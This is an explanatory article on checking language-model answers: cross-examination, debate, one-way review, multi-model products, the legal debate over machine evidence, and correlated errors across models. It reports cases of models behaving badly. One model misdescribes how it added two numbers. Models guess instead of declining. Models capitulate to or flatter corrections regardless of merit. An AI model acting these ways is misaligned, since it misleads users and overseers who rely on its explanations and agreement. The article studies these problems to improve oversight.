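# Cross-examination between language models: why it is rare and what it would require

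## What it means to cross-examine an answer

Cross-examination between language models is a way of checking an answer. One model questions another about what it wrote, and someone compares the replies with the answer's own text or with outside evidence. The term comes from the courtroom, where a lawyer for one side questions the other side's witness. Few people use the method with language models. Someone who doubts a model's answer will more often put the same question to a second model and compare the results. The two answers may differ, and neither model has to defend its own.

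The answerer is the model whose answer someone wants to check. The challenger looks for faults in that answer. Papers on debate call it a critic, and it acts as an examiner when it works by asking questions. The judge, which may be a person, a model or an ordinary program, decides whether to accept the answer.

### What a reader can tell from an answer

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. It answers a question one word or part of a word at a time, and each choice depends on the text so far. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a chain of thought, form the model's reasoning trace. Companies often hide the trace from users, and a second model that checks the answer usually receives only the answer.

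The same report includes a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that wrote no reasoning trace answered "sugar cube" and explained how this fit every line, saying, for example, that a sugar cube is white but looks dark in a cup of coffee. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the correct answer, the coffee bean. The wrong answer was as orderly as the right one, so a reader who did not know the solution could tell little from the wording.

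People do rely on wording when they judge an answer. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), human evaluators graded answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks grew denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible. Readers also take a statement with no marker of doubt as a confident one, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). Asking the model how sure it is may not help. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could tell an author's age from a text. For five of them, stated confidence either had no relation to correctness or tended to be higher when they were wrong. The model that wrote the most specific diagnosis of its own error was also the least accurate and the most confident when it judged the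 texts blind. These confidence results come from one narrow task.

A model asked to explain its answer may also misdescribe how it produced that answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that is now old, added 36 and 59. Inside the model, two paths worked in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it instead described carrying the 1, as schoolchildren do. That is a correct description of how people add, but it lacked faithfulness, which is the degree to which a trace or explanation states what actually produced the answer. A challenger therefore cannot assume that a reply to "how did you get this?" records what happened, and has to test the reply against something else.

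### Contestation

Contestation is an exchange with four parts. A challenger attacks a specific claim, and the claim's author must reply to that attack. Someone then checks the reply against something outside it, such as the author's earlier statements, a document or a calculation. Finally, a decision depends on the result, so the answer can be revised or rejected.

The attack has to name a claim, because a general doubt ("are you sure?") lets the author get by with general reassurance. The duty to reply protects the answer as much as it exposes it, since challengers make mistakes too and the author may be the only party able to point them out. If nobody checks the reply against anything, the more fluent side has the advantage. And if no decision depends on the exchange, the user is left with the original answer and a discussion attached to it.

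Using courtroom terms does not guarantee any of this. *Adversarial Inquiry* (Hargadon, 2026) gives instructions for a "tribunal" of four model roles: an Investigator, an Auditor, a Contrarian and a Judge. The roles run in sequence, each building on the previous one's work. The Contrarian attacks and the Judge rules on each sub-claim separately, which is more than most checks offer. But no step sends the attack back to an author who has to answer it.

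### Six ways to check a notice period

Suppose a company wants to end its office cleaning contract and asks a model for a report on it. The report states that the company may leave on 30 days' notice. Clause 9 does set 30 days, but an amendment on the last page, which the parties signed two years later, changed this to 90. The report's section on prices cites the same amendment. Six arrangements might catch the error, each involving more contestation than the last.

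With **parallel answers**, the company gives the contract and the question to three models, none of which sees the others' work. Two answer 30 days and one answers 90. The company sees all three answers and decides for itself. The disagreement is a useful warning, but if all three models had missed the last page, the company would have seen only agreement. Researchers call errors correlated when different models make mistakes on the same questions more often than they would by chance.

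In a **vote**, a program counts the answers and picks the most common one, so thirty days wins two to one. The company may never learn that one model answered differently, and the amendment that led it to do so doesn't affect the count.

In a **group discussion**, which many papers call multi-agent debate, the three models read each other's answers and may revise their own over one or more rounds, before a vote or a summary decides the final answer. The two models that overlooked the amendment can now read about it in the third model's answer, and they may go back to the last page. But nothing requires any of the models to address the amendment, so the two may ignore it, or the third may switch to the majority's answer.

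A **one-way review** gives the finished report to a second model, with or without the contract, and asks it to criticise or rewrite the text. If the reviewer has the contract and reads to the end, it changes 30 days to 90 and the company receives a corrected report. The answerer never sees the criticism, which does no harm here because the reviewer is right. But if the amendment had applied only to a second building, 30 days would have been correct. The same change would then have put an error into the report, and the answerer would have had no chance to object.

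**Cross-examination** gives the answerer that chance. The challenger has the report and the contract. It asks which clause sets the notice period, and the answerer names clause 9. It asks whether any later document changes clause 9, and the answerer says none does. After both replies, the challenger presents the report's section on prices, which cites the amendment, and the line of the amendment that replaces clause 9. The answerer must explain the conflict or withdraw the claim. A judge, here an employee of the company, sees the questions, the replies and the two passages, and rules that the period is 90 days. The order matters because the answerer commits itself before it learns what evidence the challenger has. In a 2023 experiment, language models took these roles.

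The judge needs the passages as well as the replies, because a model may drop a correct answer when someone challenges it without showing a fault, which is called capitulation. Losey (2025), in *Cross-Examine Your AI*, advises lawyers to do the questioning themselves and offers a hypothetical close to this one, in which a lawyer asks for the exact contract language and any amendments, and the model rereads the contract and reverses itself. Losey concludes that a model becomes "accurate under pressure". But his cases are invented, and in all of them the first answer was wrong or rested on a guess, so they don't show how often the same pressure would overturn a correct answer.

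In a **judged debate**, two models take opposite sides, one arguing for 30 days and the other for 90. Both have the contract, and each reads and answers the other's arguments. The judge is usually less capable than the debaters and may not have read the contract, so it decides from their arguments and the passages they quote. Answers are contested most in this arrangement, since both are attacked and both sides must reply. Researchers proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Its drawback is that one model has to argue for the wrong answer and may do so convincingly. Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed.

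### What a court supplies

In a trial, the questions come from an opposing lawyer who has prepared for the witness and whose client stands to lose if false testimony goes unchallenged. A judge or jury has the power to disbelieve the witness.

Expert witnesses are the nearest parallel to a model that writes reports, and American law requires the side calling them to disclose a great deal before trial. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an expert whom a party hires to testify must normally provide a written report. The report must contain every opinion the expert will express and the basis for it, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas explained in one opinion. It must also contain the "facts or data considered by the witness", a requirement the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio quoted in an order on another expert. "Considered"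 is broader than "relied on" because it includes material the expert read and set aside. If the answerer in the cleaning case had to file such a list, the amendment would be on it, and the challenger would know to ask why the answerer ignored it when giving the notice period.

In Minnesota, an expert may give an opinion in court without first disclosing the data behind it, but may have to disclose the data under cross-examination. The committee comment in Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 705. Disclosure of Facts or Data Underlying Expert Opinion* explains that the rule relies on cross-examination to expose an opinion's weaknesses, so the opponent needs to know the opinion and its basis in advance. If the opponent doesn't, the court should, on request, require the expert to lay out the full foundation before giving the opinion.

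Earlier statements are the other main tool. A witness who tells the court one thing and told the police another has to explain the difference. In federal criminal cases, the Jencks Act requires the prosecution to hand over its witnesses' earlier statements on the subject of their testimony once they have testified. In written testimony in U.S. Courts' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth listed rough equivalents for software, including access to the program, its training and validation data, and its earlier output on the same subject.

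### Where the comparison fails

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the US federal rules of evidence, has been considering how courts should treat machine output offered without an expert witness. The committee observed that a jury can weigh a human expert's testimony in light of cross-examination, while an opponent of machine output may have to rely on reports, data and the testimony of other experts (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2025). In May 2026 it stated that "an AI process cannot be cross-examined" (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). It redrafted its proposed Rule 707 so that a party offering such output would ordinarily have to bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. The proposal went back for further study in June, according to the timeline in *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, by the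 law firm Proskauer.

The Committee's example was a program that compares two works of art and cannot answer questions. A language model will reply to any question about its answer, at once and at length, but it is doubtful how far the reply can be trusted. Kaitlyn Stone, a lawyer who also submitted testimony to U.S. Courts, listed what an opponent would want to learn from a machine: which data it prioritised, which alternatives it rejected, and whether it took account of the circumstances of the case. A language model will answer all of these questions, but the example of 36 and 59 shows that a fluent answer can be false.

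A human witness can answer questions about last March because they were there and remember it. A model retains nothing from one session to the next unless software stores the text and supplies it again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists memory among the tools that developers add to a model. If the company opens a new session tomorrow and asks why the report gave 30 days, the model will read its own report with no memory of writing it and suggest a reason. A model also takes no oath, and it can't be charged with perjury, lose a fee or damage its career by giving a false reply. The challenger has no client, so only its training or instructions can lead it to look for faults.

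The missing memory has one advantage for the challenger, who can put the same question in twenty fresh sessions and compare the replies, which no court can do with a witness. The law also allows a statement to be attacked without live questioning. Roth pointed to a federal rule that lets a party discredit an absent person's statement, including with that person's inconsistent statements. Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School would build on this part of the law. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) reports that he proposes to treat AI systems' statements as hearsay, the category that covers a witness's account of what another person said, and to use the existing exceptions to decide which statements are usable. The Committee thinks the hearsay rule probably does not fit, because its remedy is cross-examination. They disagree about whether testing a statement requires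 its author to be present or only a good enough record.

### The measures

The cleaning contract can illustrate a handful of statistics used in experiments on checking. Suppose the report makes 100 claims and 90 are right. Its accuracy, the share of claims that are right, is 90%. A challenger flags 12 claims as wrong, and 6 of them really are.

Precision is the share of flags that hit a real error: 6 of 12, or 50%. Recall is the share of real errors that the challenger found: 6 of 10, or 60%. F1 combines the two in one number:

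F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.6) ≈ 0.55

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A challenger that flagged all 100 claims would have 100% recall but only 10% precision, giving it an F1 of 0.18. When errors are rare, accuracy is a poorer guide to a challenger's skill than F1. The challenger in this example sorted 90 of the 100 claims correctly, catching 6 errors and leaving 84 correct claims unflagged, but a challenger that never flagged anything would also have scored 90%.

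If the answerer corrects the 6 real errors and defends the 6 correct claims, the report's accuracy rises from 90% to 96%, a gain of 6 percentage points. The number of errors falls by 60%, so the same result can look small or large depending on which figure a paper reports. If the answerer instead accepts all 12 flags, it removes 6 errors but adds 6 new ones, and accuracy stays at 90%.

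## How answers are checked in everyday use

The person who reads a chatbot's answer or an AI search summary is the first check on it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people, found that about half of American adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them every day. About four in ten adults look for information with a chatbot, and 38% of employed adults use one for work tasks. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results.

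### Checking inside the conversation

A company that runs a chatbot can observe some of this checking directly. For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations between people and its model Claude from one week of January 2026. The researchers kept only conversations with several exchanges and dropped greetings, test messages and small talk. An older Claude model then marked each of 11 behaviours as present or absent in each conversation.

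Users refined their request or built on an earlier reply in 85.7% of the conversations. They pointed out that the model might be missing context in 20.3%, questioned reasoning that didn't hold up in 15.8%, and checked important facts and claims in 8.7%. People often returned to the model, but mostly to get more or better work from it.

Even the 15.8% figure is probably higher than the share of conversations in which users contested a claim. Anthropic describes questioning the reasoning as asking the model to explain its rationale, and a conversation counted if it contained one such request. A user who asks "why?" and accepts the explanation has not checked the reply against anything else. The explanation may also be false when the answer is right, as in the earlier example of adding 36 and 59.

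About one conversation in eight produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. In these conversations, users were more likely to state their goal, specify a format and supply examples, but less likely to check the model's work. They questioned the model's reasoning in 13% of conversations with an artifact, compared with 16.2% of those without. They checked facts in 5.5% of conversations with an artifact, compared with 9.2% of those without, or about 40% less often.

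The sample had 1,209 artifact conversations and 8,621 others, so chance alone is unlikely to explain these gaps. But the gaps are modest. Most of the behaviours varied by 1 to 5 points from one day of the week to the next, and Anthropic treated this as a sign of stability.

Anthropic offers three explanations for the fall. Users may assume that work is finished because it looks finished. Artifacts may involve tasks where factual precision matters less, such as designing a screen. Or users may check the work elsewhere, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it recorded only what people typed into the chat. A user who compared every figure in a report with the original documents and found no errors would be counted as not having checked the report.

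The sample also covers only one company's users, who were probably early adopters, and leaves out anyone who asked a single question, read the answer and left. The study found that users questioned reasoning in 17.9% of conversations where they refined their request and in 3.2% of the rest. Anthropic encourages people to continue the conversation partly for this reason. But a user who objects to an answer has usually continued the conversation by objecting, so the two measures overlap.

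The Indian news site ThePrint covered the study under the headline *Only 3.1% of AI users question the codes, documents produced by AI* (2026). ThePrint mistook the 3.1-point fall for the share of users who question anything, which was actually 13%. It also changed "augmentative", Anthropic's word for treating the model as a thought partner, to "argumentative". A reader who opened the study could have caught both errors.

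### What people say they do

Surveys can cover checks that leave no trace in a chat, although people may not describe their own habits accurately. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), from the University of Oxford, covered AI-generated answers in search results. Across the countries surveyed, 54% of people had seen one in the previous week. Of these, 33% said they always or often clicked the links in the answer, 37% said they sometimes did, and 28% said they rarely or never did.

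The Institute asked a similar question about chatbots for its *Digital News Report 2026*. Among people who get news from chatbots, 42% said they always or often click through to the original source, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* noted that the share ranged from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that only 4% of people click through. The two figures are consistent because the 4% is a share of everyone surveyed in 27 markets, and only about 10% of them use chatbots for news in a given week.

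Chatbot users who click through to a link aren't necessarily checking the answer. The Decoder reports that 44% of those who click through do so to verify facts and 43% to check the source. Others may just want to read more.

F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026) gives more detailed figures, from a survey of 1,500 people in the United States and Britain in April 2026. F-Secure has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells security software to consumers, and its survey also asked what security features would persuade people to use chatbots. Its notes on method don't explain how it recruited respondents. Between 1,045 and 1,165 chatbot users answered each question on use.

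Of these users, 35.5% said they rarely or never check answers that sound confident, 34.6% said they check only sometimes, and 29.9% said they check regularly. Almost nine in ten nevertheless thought that checking was fully or mostly their own responsibility. Among people who used chatbots for many kinds of task, 41.4% rarely or never checked, compared with 25.8% of those who used them for only a few. F-Secure acknowledges that wide use may make people less cautious, or that people who were never cautious may use chatbots more widely.

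The most common reason people gave for not checking was that they had no reliable source to check against (37.5%), followed by the answer already looking good enough (34.4%). Fewer said that checking takes too long (19.2%) or that they did not know how to do it (15.4%).

When survey respondents do check an answer, 76.8% search online, 53.5% rely on what they already know, and one in five asks the same chatbot again. In a separate question, 35.3% said they had used AI to check AI, which F-Secure considers risky because a second copy of the same kind of system gives no independent evidence. That argument is strong when the user repeats the question to the same model, but weaker when a different model checks the first answer against a document. The survey did not distinguish between these cases or ask whether anyone had taken the second model's objection back to the first.

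### How often models guess

These habits would matter less if models admitted when they did not know something. Only some now do so reliably. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, on which a model may decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is how often a model guessed instead of declining, among the questions it did not answer correctly.

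Artificial Analysis put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

A rate of 59% means that the model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, on 59% of the questions it doesn't get right. It does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. Suppose two models each face 1,000 questions and answer 600 correctly. A model with a rate of 59% gives wrong answers to 236 of the remaining 400, while one with a rate of 4% gives 16. Both models know the same amount, but more than a quarter of the first model's 836 answers are wrong, and the wording may not show the user which ones.

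The test uses questions with known answers, so it can't measure how often models guess in ordinary work, where many questions are easier and a model may be able to search the web. It does show that a strong model may still answer when it should decline. A good challenger could help by asking for the source of a particular claim. If the answerer has none, the user learns that the claim may be a guess, despite its confident wording.

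### Products that use several models

Several companies have built a second model into their products so users do not have to arrange the check themselves. Microsoft has two such features in Researcher, a tool in its Copilot assistant that searches the web and a customer's files to write a report. TestingCatalog's *Microsoft 365 Copilot gets Critique and Council modes* covered their launch in March 2026.

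In Critique, as Microsoft describes it, OpenAI's GPT writes a draft and Anthropic's Claude reviews it. Claude improves the report's structure and completeness, favours reputable sources and makes sure that citations support the key statements before the user receives the report. Microsoft does not describe a step in which Claude's objections go back to GPT.

The other feature, which Microsoft announced as Council and now calls Model Council, gives the same question to GPT and Claude at the same time. It keeps both reports in full and adds a summary of where they agree, where they differ and what is unique to each. The user picks one report or combines them, and has to find out which is right where they conflict.

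Both features were in limited release when Microsoft wrote these instructions. Customers needed a Copilot licence and a place in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme, and an administrator had to allow Anthropic's models. A copy of Microsoft's product roadmap, *RM558538* (2026), still listed Critique as in development on 4 August 2026.

Microsoft claims a large gain for Critique on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks designed by the search company Perplexity. Think Intelligence's *Microsoft pits GPT against Claude in bold new Copilot feature* reports scores of 57.4 for Researcher with Critique, 50.4 for Perplexity's own Deep Research and 42.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 working alone. The 13.88% gain in the launch coverage matches the first two scores, since 57.4 is 7 points, or about 13.9%, higher than 50.4.

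That comparison cannot isolate the reviewer's contribution, because Perplexity's product also differs from Microsoft's in its search tools, instructions and report planning, any of which could account for part of the 7 points. Collab365's *Microsoft Copilot Researcher adds multi-AI critique and council* (2026) described the gain as an improvement over "single-model outputs" and credited it to both features, which goes further than the scores support. A fair test of the review would run Researcher on the same tasks with Critique on and off, and count both the errors Claude removed and the correct statements it changed. The scores also date from the launch in March, and newer models have since replaced Claude Opus 4.6.

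Perplexity launched Model Council in February 2026. It sent a question to three models at once, and another model combined their answers into one and showed where they disagreed. The combining model also tried to resolve those disagreements, so it had more influence than the summary in Microsoft's version.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had published a similar program, LLM Council, in November 2025. Several models first answer the question separately. Each then ranks the answers for accuracy and insight, with the models' names removed, which is meant to stop a model from favouring its own work. A "chairman" model writes the final answer from the answers and rankings. But the models judge each answer as a whole, and the model that wrote it does not have to respond. Karpathy presented the program as a weekend project that he did not intend to maintain.

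Programmers have something closer to an exchange between models. In 2026 OpenAI released a plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, that lets a user have OpenAI's own assistant, Codex, review the code. One command runs an adversarial review, in which Codex challenges the design and its assumptions. The user reads the findings and decides what to do about them. An optional setting, the review gate, makes Codex review Claude's work whenever Claude is about to finish. If Codex finds a problem, Claude must keep working to address it.

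| Product | What the second model sees | Can the first model reply? | Who decides | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique (Microsoft) | GPT's draft report | No | Claude, by revising the draft | One-way review |
| Model Council (Microsoft) | The question, but not the other report | No | The user, with the help of a summary | Parallel answers |
| Model Council (Perplexity) | The question, but not the other answers | No | A further model, which combines the answers | Parallel answers with a synthesis |
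| LLM Council (Karpathy) | The question, then all the answers without names | No | A chairman model | Parallel answers, then one-way review |
| Codex plugin (OpenAI) | The code and recent changes | With the review gate on, Claude must act on the findings | The user, or the two assistants when the gate is on | One-way review, with some contestation when the gate is on |

The review gate meets more of the conditions for contestation than the other products do. Each objection concerns a particular piece of work and goes to that work's author, which must deal with it before finishing. But the gate has no separate judge. If Claude disagrees with Codex, it can argue or give in, and giving in may be quicker. Disputes about code are easier to settle than disputes about a written report, because a program can often run the code and test it.

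None of the five products amounts to cross-examination, because in none of them does the challenger put a series of questions to the answerer.

### Evidence with no witness to question

In court, the opposing party has a strong reason to challenge a machine's answer and a legal right to test the evidence against it. Even there, American rule-makers have not settled how a party should test a machine's answer.

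They are concerned about a gap in the existing rules. An expert who relies on AI must show that the method is reliable under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, and the other side can question the expert about it. But a party might instead offer the output through a non-expert witness who, as the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules put it, merely "pressed the button". Jeffrey Bellin writes, in an abstract reprinted on Legal Theory Blog, that no rule directly prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

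The Committee published a draft Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. Under the text that Law360 quotes, a court could admit machine-generated evidence without an expert only if the evidence met the standards that Rule 702 sets for expert opinion. It would have to help the court, rest on sufficient facts, and come from reliable methods that were reliably applied to the case.

In response, the Justice Department argued that existing rules already cover such evidence and that the new one "is likely to create problems where few problems currently exist", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The American Bar Association also called the rule redundant, LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed, telling the Committee that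 parties were already presenting AI output without expert testimony, especially in criminal cases.

The May 2026 redraft would ordinarily require an expert. In exceptional circumstances, a party could rely instead on other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate, but it would have to notify its opponent in advance.

Under the draft note to the redraft, a judge should usually consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, what records it keeps, and whether its output can be reproduced. The other factors are whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, whether the opponent can get access to it, and whether the opponent has received the kind of information that a human expert would have to disclose. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually find that the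 party has not shown the method to be reliable, although validation studies may overcome this. The note also suggests that the judge might warn the jury that machines make errors.

Most of these measures test the system in general. That suits a program that repeats one narrow task, such as comparing fingerprints or works of art, better than it suits a language model, because each report the model writes may answer a question nobody has asked it before. If a study showed that a model reads notice periods correctly in 97% of contracts, the cleaning company would have good reason to trust the report in most cases, but it would not find out about the amendment on the last page unless someone tested that particular claim.

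The rule's prospects have weakened since the spring. In May the Committee decided not to publish the redraft, which would need a new round of public comment, and to consult technology experts at its autumn meeting first. It also left open whether any amendment is necessary. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was then more than three years from taking effect. Later in the year Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, citing obstacles including the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rule-making and disagreement over how to define AI. Bellin's abstract goes further, saying the proposal "did not survive its public comment period". The states have not agreed on a solution either.

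### Why challenge is rare

People who design and study these systems offer several explanations for the rarity of real challenge. The evidence for them is uneven.

The effect of a finished appearance on checking has the best support. Anthropic observed less questioning and less fact-checking when Claude produced an artifact. In F-Secure's survey, a third of the respondents who explained why they didn't check an answer said it already looked good enough. On another question, 47.3% agreed that if a response sounds right, they do not question it further. Anthropic's observations of behaviour are therefore consistent with what people told F-Secure about themselves, but neither source shows that the appearance caused the lack of checking. Testing that would require an experiment that gives people the same content in rough and polished form.

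In F-Secure's survey, the most common reason for not checking an answer was having nothing to check it against, a reason that rarely appears in discussions of the subject. Cross-examination may still be possible in such cases, because some of the evidence a challenger needs can come from the answer itself. A challenger could have found the conflict between two sections of the cleaning report without an outside source, although it would have needed the contract to settle it.

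Cross-examination is slow because each question depends on the last reply, so the models have to take turns. Thirty questions and thirty replies at ten seconds each would take ten minutes. When three models answer the same question separately, they can work at the same time, and the user waits only for the slowest. There is only partial evidence that delay puts users off. About a fifth of F-Secure's respondents said that checking takes too long, but they meant the time they spend checking answers themselves, so how much a slower product would deter them has to be inferred.

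The same exchange is expensive. Suppose the contract and the report total 20,000 words. To give three parallel answers, the models read at most 60,000 words. If one model rereads everything at each of the 60 turns, the total is 1.2 million. Developers can reduce the cost by storing text that a model has already processed, or by limiting the questions to the few claims on which a decision depends. OpenAI warns that the review gate in its Codex plugin can start a long loop between the two assistants and quickly use up a user's allowance. Researchers have also measured the cost of a one-way review. Cost may be what keeps companies from offering cross-examination, but this is an inference, since none of the companies described here has given that as its reason.

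The products that combine models have no place for a reply. Microsoft's Critique passes the report from GPT to Claude and then to the user, and the councils pass several answers on to a summary. In an ordinary chat, the user can type an objection at any time. Users refined their request in 85.7% of conversations, so people know how to continue, and the interface can't explain why individual users so seldom challenge an answer. In the multi-model products, the lack of a place for a reply may be a result of low demand as much as a cause of rare challenge, because a company has little reason to build a step that few customers have asked for.

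Tests that score only the final answer may also discourage companies from letting a model reply to another model's objections. DRACO grades finished research reports, and AA-Omniscience grades whether a model answered correctly, guessed or declined. Neither gives credit for defending a correct claim against a bad objection. A company that added a right of reply would pay for every exchange but score higher on DRACO only when the reply improved the report. However, there is no direct evidence that developers have dropped such a feature because of this incentive.

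Hidden reasoning is the least supported explanation for current practice. A challenger who can't see the reasoning trace has less to question, but can often find errors in everyday answers without it. For example, a reviewer can open a cited page and see whether it supports the sentence, as Claude is supposed to do in Critique. People who don't check the visible text also might not study a longer reasoning trace if they could see it.

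Some users may also have found that they learn little by challenging a chatbot's answer. One respondent told F-Secure that when she corrected a chatbot that was wrong, it immediately replied "of course, you are right", which made her doubt its reliability in general. If a model agrees with a correction whether or not the correction is sound, its agreement is not evidence of an error, and a user who has noticed this has good reason to search the web instead.

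## What votes and group discussions among models show

When two models give the same answer, a reader has more reason to believe it. How much more depends on how often the two models make the same mistake.

### Shared mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers on two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. Stanford's HELM leaderboard covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. The average pair matched on 60% of the questions both got wrong, but would match on only a third if they chose at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average pair matched on 42%, against 13% by chance.

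Wrong answers may match more than chance would predict partly because people who write exam questions include wrong options that look right. But pairs of models from the same company, of similar size or with the same underlying architecture matched more often than other pairs. So did pairs of accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for those factors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

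Suppose two models answer the same 100 four-option questions and each gets 20 wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 20% of 20 questions, or 4, and by chance they choose the same wrong option on a third of those, or 1.3. Both are right on 64. They therefore agree on 65.3 answers, of which about 2% are wrong.

Now suppose the models are both wrong on 12 questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, or 7.2. Each model is wrong alone on another 8, so both are right on the remaining 72. They agree on 79.2 answers, of which 7.2, or about 9%, are wrong.

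| Out of 100 questions | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| Both wrong, same option | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| Both wrong, different options | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| One right, one wrong | 32 | 16 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 2% | 9% |

The models with correlated errors look more reliable to someone who doesn't know the right answers, because they agree on 79 questions instead of 65. Yet an answer they agree on is more than four times as likely to be wrong. Their disagreements also expose only about 13 of the first model's 20 mistakes, instead of nearly 19.

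The 60% is the Helm average, but the 12 joint errors are an assumption, because Kim and colleagues' measure covers only questions that both models got wrong and doesn't show how common those are. With 12 joint errors, if the models' wrong answers matched only by chance, about 5% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong.

Even in a larger panel, all the models can make the same mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes 160 questions, out of more than 12,000 in a test called MMLU-Pro, that all 37 models in the study got wrong. If the models had chosen at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular wrong option. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, so on some questions all 37 gave the same wrong answer. Those models are now old, but Kim and colleagues' finding about accurate models gives no reason to expect better ones to differ more.

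Researchers disagree about why models fail together. Any group of models will tend to fail on the same hard questions, even if the models have little else in common. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, tried to separate the effect of question difficulty from that of similarity between models, using 27,842 questions. The median agreement between models, corrected for chance, was 0.498. After adjustment for difficulty, the median remaining correlation was −0.018, which is close to zero. However, a small dependence between model families remained in a new test of ten systems.

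Zinner published this study himself, and its method limits its conclusion. An adjustment of this kind normally estimates a question's difficulty from how the models did on it, so it counts a blind spot that every model shares as difficulty. Someone comparing two answers faces the same risk whether the models share a blind spot or the question is hard. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, since a model from another company won't help with a question that is hard for all of them.

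Mixing model families seems to help somewhat. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compares how 15 open-weight models from five families judged the same claims, using verdicts read from each model's internal activity rather than its text. The correlation between errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26 when the paired models came from different families.

A user can't tell how accurate a panel is from how often its members agree. In a hypothetical case from *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026), three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts accept 120 of the 200. Unless the reviewers erred independently, the pattern of nominations before the experts' review would have been equally consistent with a panel whose choices were all good, all bad or 60% good.

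The experts' verdicts still leave open how many good papers the panel missed. Among the good papers that reviewer C did not nominate, reviewer A alone nominated 30, reviewer B alone nominated 30, and both nominated 6. A therefore found 6 of B's 36, or a sixth. If A also found a sixth of the good papers that B missed, then A's 30 are a sixth of 180, which leaves 150 that nobody nominated. If A and B tend to pick the same papers, the number missed is higher. The panel has therefore found 120 of at least 270 good papers, or at most 44%, and a fourth reviewer of the same kind would add no more than 30.

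### Panels of AI reviewers

Scientific conferences keep records of their human reviewers' comments and decisions, so researchers can compare a panel of models with a panel of people. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. The comparison followed four stages of review: independent reviews, the authors' rebuttal, discussion among the reviewers, and the decision by an area chair, the senior researcher who weighs the reviews.

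A single model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as closely as another human's did, but a panel of eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans', so each extra model added less than an extra person would have. The eight models combined also failed to mention 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

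When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). Wei and colleagues found that the shared errors persisted through the rebuttal, the discussion and the final decision. They tried six remedies, such as using more diverse models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

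The researchers also had nine models act as area chair. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, but on 5.8% when they read the human ones. All nine recommended accepting one paper that the conference had rejected, but most recommended rejecting it when they had the human reviews. Some of this gap is unsurprising, because the conferences had based their decisions on those same human reviews.

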